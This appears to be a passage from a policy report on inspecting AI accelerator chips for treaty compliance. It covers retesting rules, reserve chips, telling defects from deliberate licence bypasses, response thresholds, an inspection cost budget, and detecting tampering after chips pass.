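Some chips will fail inspection even if the manufacturer is honest. If an electrical test wrongly fails 0.1% of genuine chips, it will flag 1,000 in a run of a million. The two sides should agree before the first failure on how to investigate failures, because afterwards each will prefer the rule that helps its case.

Suppose one accelerator fails the licence tests because 300 of its adders keep working without a licence. Either a dirty contact or a bypass might explain this.

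### Repeating the test

When a medicine fails a laboratory test, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) tells the laboratory to look for its own mistakes first, while it still has the material it tested. If it finds a clear error, it can set the result aside but must keep the record. If it doesn't, the manufacturer must investigate its production too. The laboratory must fix the maximum number of retests in advance, and a second analyst should often carry them out.

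The limit is meant to prevent what the FDA calls "testing into compliance", or repeating a test until the sample passes. If an altered chip had a 20% chance of passing each test, a laboratory that allowed ten attempts would have an 89% chance of getting at least one pass.

To retest the failed accelerator, technicians would clean the contacts, move the chip to another tester and repeat the same inputs at the same voltage and temperature. If it then passes, the inspector still can't ignore the first result, because a bypass might depend on a condition the technicians haven't reproduced. The FDA likewise holds that when a medicine fails a test, a later pass does not cancel the failure unless the laboratory finds an error.

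Technicians also need to recheck suspicious images. A speck of residue can look like a wire joining two others, but cleaning the surface will often remove it. They can clean a layer only while it is still there. Waiting a day for software to analyse each of the 20 finest layers would add almost three weeks per chip. Technicians could instead run a quick check on each layer and pause only if it found an added or missing connection.

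### Reserve chips

Chemical weapons inspectors keep spare material for disputes. They divide a sample into eight portions, according to *Sampling and Analysis* by the OPCW, the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. They give one to the inspected state, use two on site and set aside five. If they need outside analysis, they send portions to at least two independent laboratories. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, these laboratories must be accredited and pass regular proficiency tests, which cover chain of custody as well as chemistry.

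An inspector can't divide a chip into eight identical portions, but neighbouring chips on the wafer are good substitutes because an altered mask would normally change all of them. For each chip the inspector takes apart, they could seal two more from the same wafer, one for a second laboratory and one for the producer's experts.

A chip producer should have the same rights at the opening of a reserve sample as an athlete has in a doping case. The World Anti-Doping Agency's *International Standard for Laboratories* lets an athlete whose "A" sample tests positive ask for a test of the "B" sample and attend with up to two representatives. They or an independent witness check the seal and the code on the container, then watch the laboratory open and reseal it.

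If the B sample is negative, the athlete's result becomes negative. A chip treaty shouldn't copy this rule, because two chips from one wafer can differ. If someone used fuses or an electron beam to alter 10 of a wafer's 60 chips, and the inspector found one, there would be a 72% chance that both reserve chips were genuine. A clean reserve should therefore lead to more testing. WADA notes that a negative B sample doesn't necessarily mean the A result was wrong, and it requires the laboratory to investigate the discrepancy.

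WADA also lets laboratories reanalyse stored samples with methods developed after the athlete gave them. Inspectors could keep some reserve chips for years in case microscopes improve, particularly at detecting changes in semiconductor doping.

### Evidence from a chip that no longer exists

Space agencies often destroy some parts from a lot to check the rest. The European Space Agency's *Destructive Physical Analysis of EEE Components* (2024) requires laboratories to file results and images under each part's serial number, label every image with the type of microscope and the magnification, and store what remains of the part.

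To link the remains to a particular accelerator, technicians record its identifying number before opening the package, then engrave that number on the die and its carrier. After imaging each layer, they give both sides a hash of the images so that nobody can edit them later without being detected. They also seal the memory stacks and other leftover pieces.

*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* suggests that inspectors could stop halfway through the analysis and use the rest of the chip as evidence. This works if the suspicious wire is still there. If technicians have already removed it, the vias below may show where it connected. The notes also suggest doing the analysis in public, as in some vote recounts. A producer would probably refuse to show its layout to the public, but observers from both sides could watch.

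### Defect, revision or evasion

Suppose the laboratory finds an extra wire in the failed accelerator. The inspector should collect the reserves and copy the factory's records before asking the producer about it, so that nobody can change the evidence to fit the explanation. The pattern across other chips then helps to separate three possible causes:

| | Manufacturing defect | Undeclared revision | Deliberate evasion |
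|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Ragged or missing material | A neat change | A neat change |
| Within a wafer | Scattered chips, or every chip if a mask was dirty | Every chip | Every chip or selected ones |
| Across lots | Comes and goes with a machine fault | Every lot after a certain date | A few wafers or lots, or all of them if the master design changed |
| Records | Lower yield, repairs or cleaning | A design change and a new mask | A missing mask record or inconsistent logs |
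| Effect | Usually breaks a circuit | Fixes a fault or improves the chip | Lets the chip compute without a licence |

In this example, both reserves have the wire, but chips from the other 24 wafers in the lot don't. Scattered dust would not produce that pattern, and a normal revision would cover the entire lot. According to the machine's log, the foundry stripped off one layer of this wafer and printed it again because the first print was misaligned. The foundry should have the measurement that revealed the misalignment, and the inspector can image the mask used for the second print. If the measurement doesn't exist, or the mask has no such wire, the foundry's explanation fails.

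A speck on the mask can cause the same defect on every chip, because each exposure prints only one large accelerator die. A change that appears on every chip therefore isn't proof of cheating, but a speck is unlikely to make several correct connections on different layers. The inspector can add the unexpected wire to the netlist and repeat the proof that the multipliers stop when the allowance is zero. If the proof now fails, the wire is a bypass, whether or not someone added it deliberately.

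A producer might say that the wire is a late correction to the design. Aerospace laboratories already use destructive analysis to find design changes in parts, as Lilani, Devaney and colleagues (2025) explain in *Destructive Physical Analysis (DPA) of Electronic Components*. If the producer's explanation is true, inspectors should be able to check it. For instance, if the wire fixed a fault, chips without the wire should have that fault. The producer would still have broken the rule on declaring revisions, but that should carry a smaller penalty than building a bypass.

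### How strongly to respond

A single unexplained failure justifies holding the lot it came from. At $55,000 each, a lot's 1,500 chips are worth $82.5 million. If accelerators lose 2% of their value per month in storage, holding the lot for a month costs about $1.7 million. If a second chip has the same unexplained change, the inspector should also hold every lot made with the same masks and take more samples.

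Halting all shipments needs stronger evidence, such as two laboratories confirming a bypass. A producer making a million chips a year ships about 2,740 a day, worth $151 million. Chips made during a wrongful one-month halt would wait half a month on average, so together they would lose about $45 million in value. Customers would also lose computing time.

The FDA requires manufacturers to reject a batch after a confirmed failure and extend the investigation to related batches. If the investigation neither confirms the failure nor traces it to a laboratory error, the failure still counts in the decision about the batch. For some medicines that have left the factory, the manufacturer must alert the FDA within three working days. A chip treaty could set a similar deadline for telling customers and other members.

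Under Petrie's design, the authoriser could also respond by no longer issuing licences for suspect chips. Genuine chips would halt once their allowances ran out, and an inspector on site could spot any that kept running. However, the authoriser would have to know which chips to refuse, and a random nonce doesn't identify the chip that produced it. Petrie suggests giving different batches different authorisation keys to limit the damage from a stolen key, which would also let the authoriser shut down a single batch. But the keys are wired into the silicon, so each additional key would require at least one different mask for the inspector to check.

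A wrong accusation would also damage the inspector. The OPCW lists false positives among the biggest challenges of chemical sampling because they undermine trust in the results and can have serious political consequences. Until a second laboratory confirms a bypass, the inspector should report an unresolved discrepancy to both sides rather than allege a violation.

### What a complete inspection would cost

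Nobody appears to have published a full budget for inspecting a run of AI accelerators. The estimate below is for a million single-die chips made in one year. Its low case is a 5-nanometre chip and its high case a 2-nanometre chip, and many of the prices are assumptions:

| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a chip | $27,000 | $55,000 | Sourced: an H100 quote and Morgan Stanley's Rubin estimate |
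| Masks | 89, inspected once | 178, inspected twice | 89 sourced from Electronic Design; duplicates and repeats assumed |
| Time per mask | 3 hours | 5 hours | Sourced: Averroes |
| Mask inspection machine | $2,000 an hour | $5,000 an hour | Assumed |
| Electrical test of every chip | 1 minute | 5 minutes | Assumed |
| Power fingerprints | 10,000 chips, 10 minutes each | 50,000 chips, 30 minutes each | Assumed |
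| Electrical or power tester | $150 an hour | $400 an hour | Assumed |
| X-ray scans of packages | 10,000 at $50 | 50,000 at $200 | Assumed |
| Chips taken apart | 299 | 667 | Calculated from the detection target and the number of lots |
| Examining each one's interposer | $5,000 | $20,000 | Assumed |
| Delayering each one and storing its images | $20,000 | $100,000 | Assumed |
| Microscope time per chip | 15 days | 85 days | Assumed: two and five times the ideal time |
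| Microscope with 100 beams | $3,333 a day | $3,333 a day | Assumed: $5 million over 1,500 working days |
| False flags per chip | 2,000 | 20,000 | Assumed |
| Reviewing a flag | 1 minute at $100 an hour | 1 minute at $100 an hour | Assumed |
| Reserve chips | 598, resold at a 20% loss | 1,334, none resold | Assumed |
| Inspectors for sites, seals and records | 100 at $200,000 | 400 at $250,000 | Assumed |

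These inputs give the following budget:

| Work | Low: time or quantity | Low: cost | High: time or quantity | High: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask inspection | 267 machine-hours | $0.5m | 1,780 machine-hours | $8.9m |
| Electrical tests | 16,700 tester-hours | $2.5m | 83,300 tester-hours | $33.3m |
| Power fingerprints | 1,700 tester-hours | $0.3m | 25,000 tester-hours | $10.0m |
| Package checks | 10,000 scans, 299 interposers | $2.0m | 50,000 scans, 667 interposers | $23.3m |
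| Destructive imaging | 4,485 microscope-days, 10,000 analyst-hours | $21.9m | 56,695 microscope-days, 222,000 analyst-hours | $277.9m |
| Destroyed and reserve chips | 897 chips | $11.3m | 2,001 chips | $110.1m |
| Inspectors | 100 people for a year | $20.0m | 400 people for a year | $100.0m |
| **Total** | | **$58.5m** | | **$563.5m** |

The inspection would cost between $59 and $565 per chip shipped, or about 0.2% to 1% of the chip's price. The high case takes one chip from every lot, a small sample by aerospace standards. Lilani and colleagues say the usual minimum is 2% of a lot or five parts, whichever is greater, up to 30 parts. For lots of 1,500 accelerators, that minimum would destroy about 20,000 chips in total. They say that in practice laboratories most often take one to five parts.

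False flags are the most likely to push costs over this budget. The experiment by Puschner and colleagues raised about one for every 3,000 cells. At that rate, reviewing 299 accelerators would take 33 million hours and cost $3.3 billion. The low case assumes software more than 3,000 times as accurate, and the high case more than 300 times. Microscopes could also be a problem, because finishing within a year would take 15 in the low case and 189 in the high case, and buying 189 would cost $945 million.

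The budget leaves out checking the reference design, developing methods for the newest chips, and delays. If chips lose 2% of their value each month, holding every chip for 30 days would cost $540 to $1,100 per chip, more than the entire inspection. This strengthens the case for a recall rule instead of a hold.

### Changes after the chip passes

A chip that passes can still change. Someone might blow another fuse, load different firmware, edit the circuit or replace the chip.

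Fuses are the easiest to control, because a factory can blow an intact fuse but can't easily restore a blown one. The reference design can require that blowing any remaining fuse never weakens the governance feature, though it may switch off parts of the chip. The inspector can check this rule on the netlist and reread the fuses later.

Firmware can't change the rules of Petrie's blocks, but some other governance features depend on it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes a licensing system for existing chips. The chip must verify firmware before running it, block a return to older versions, and have secure memory that keeps its contents without power. If the chip accepted older versions, an owner could reinstall one with a known flaw, because its signature would still be valid. Public documentation suggests that the H100 has all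 three features. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers adapting the performance counters in today's chips, but judges this the weakest option against a determined cheat because firmware can access the counters.

Editing the circuit of a finished chip is much harder. Petrie notes that chips below 7 nanometres have features smaller than the most common editing tools can resolve. Replacing the chip would be simpler. An owner could move an approved accelerator to a secret site and put an ordinary one in its place, perhaps with a copied serial number.

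Aarne and Petrie propose a registry of chips and their owners, with random visits to check that each owner still has the chip and nobody has tampered with it. Their flexHEG devices could also log when they were on or off, and owners would have to explain any gaps, since a thief would probably switch a chip off to work on it. Cameras could watch installed chips between visits. An inspector could put a numbered seal across the heat sink, which someone would have to remove to reach the die. Technicians will sometimes break the seal for repairs, so the owner should report each repair and keep the chip available for a new test.

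Tampering would still be possible with all of these measures in place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that governance hardware needs to meet only the standard of nuclear inspections, where tampering leaves evidence.

The visits would be cheap compared with the original inspection. If owners altered 1,000 of a million chips, checking 2,990 at random would give a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. At Shavit's rate of about 1,000 chips per inspector a year, this would take three inspectors and cost $600,000 in salaries. The inspector should choose chips from the whole registry, because a sample from a few data centres could miss the one that held all the altered chips. Owners should also have to hand over chips that stop working. If 3% of the chips failed each year, an owner could otherwise hide 10,000 diverted chips among 30,000 reported as dead.
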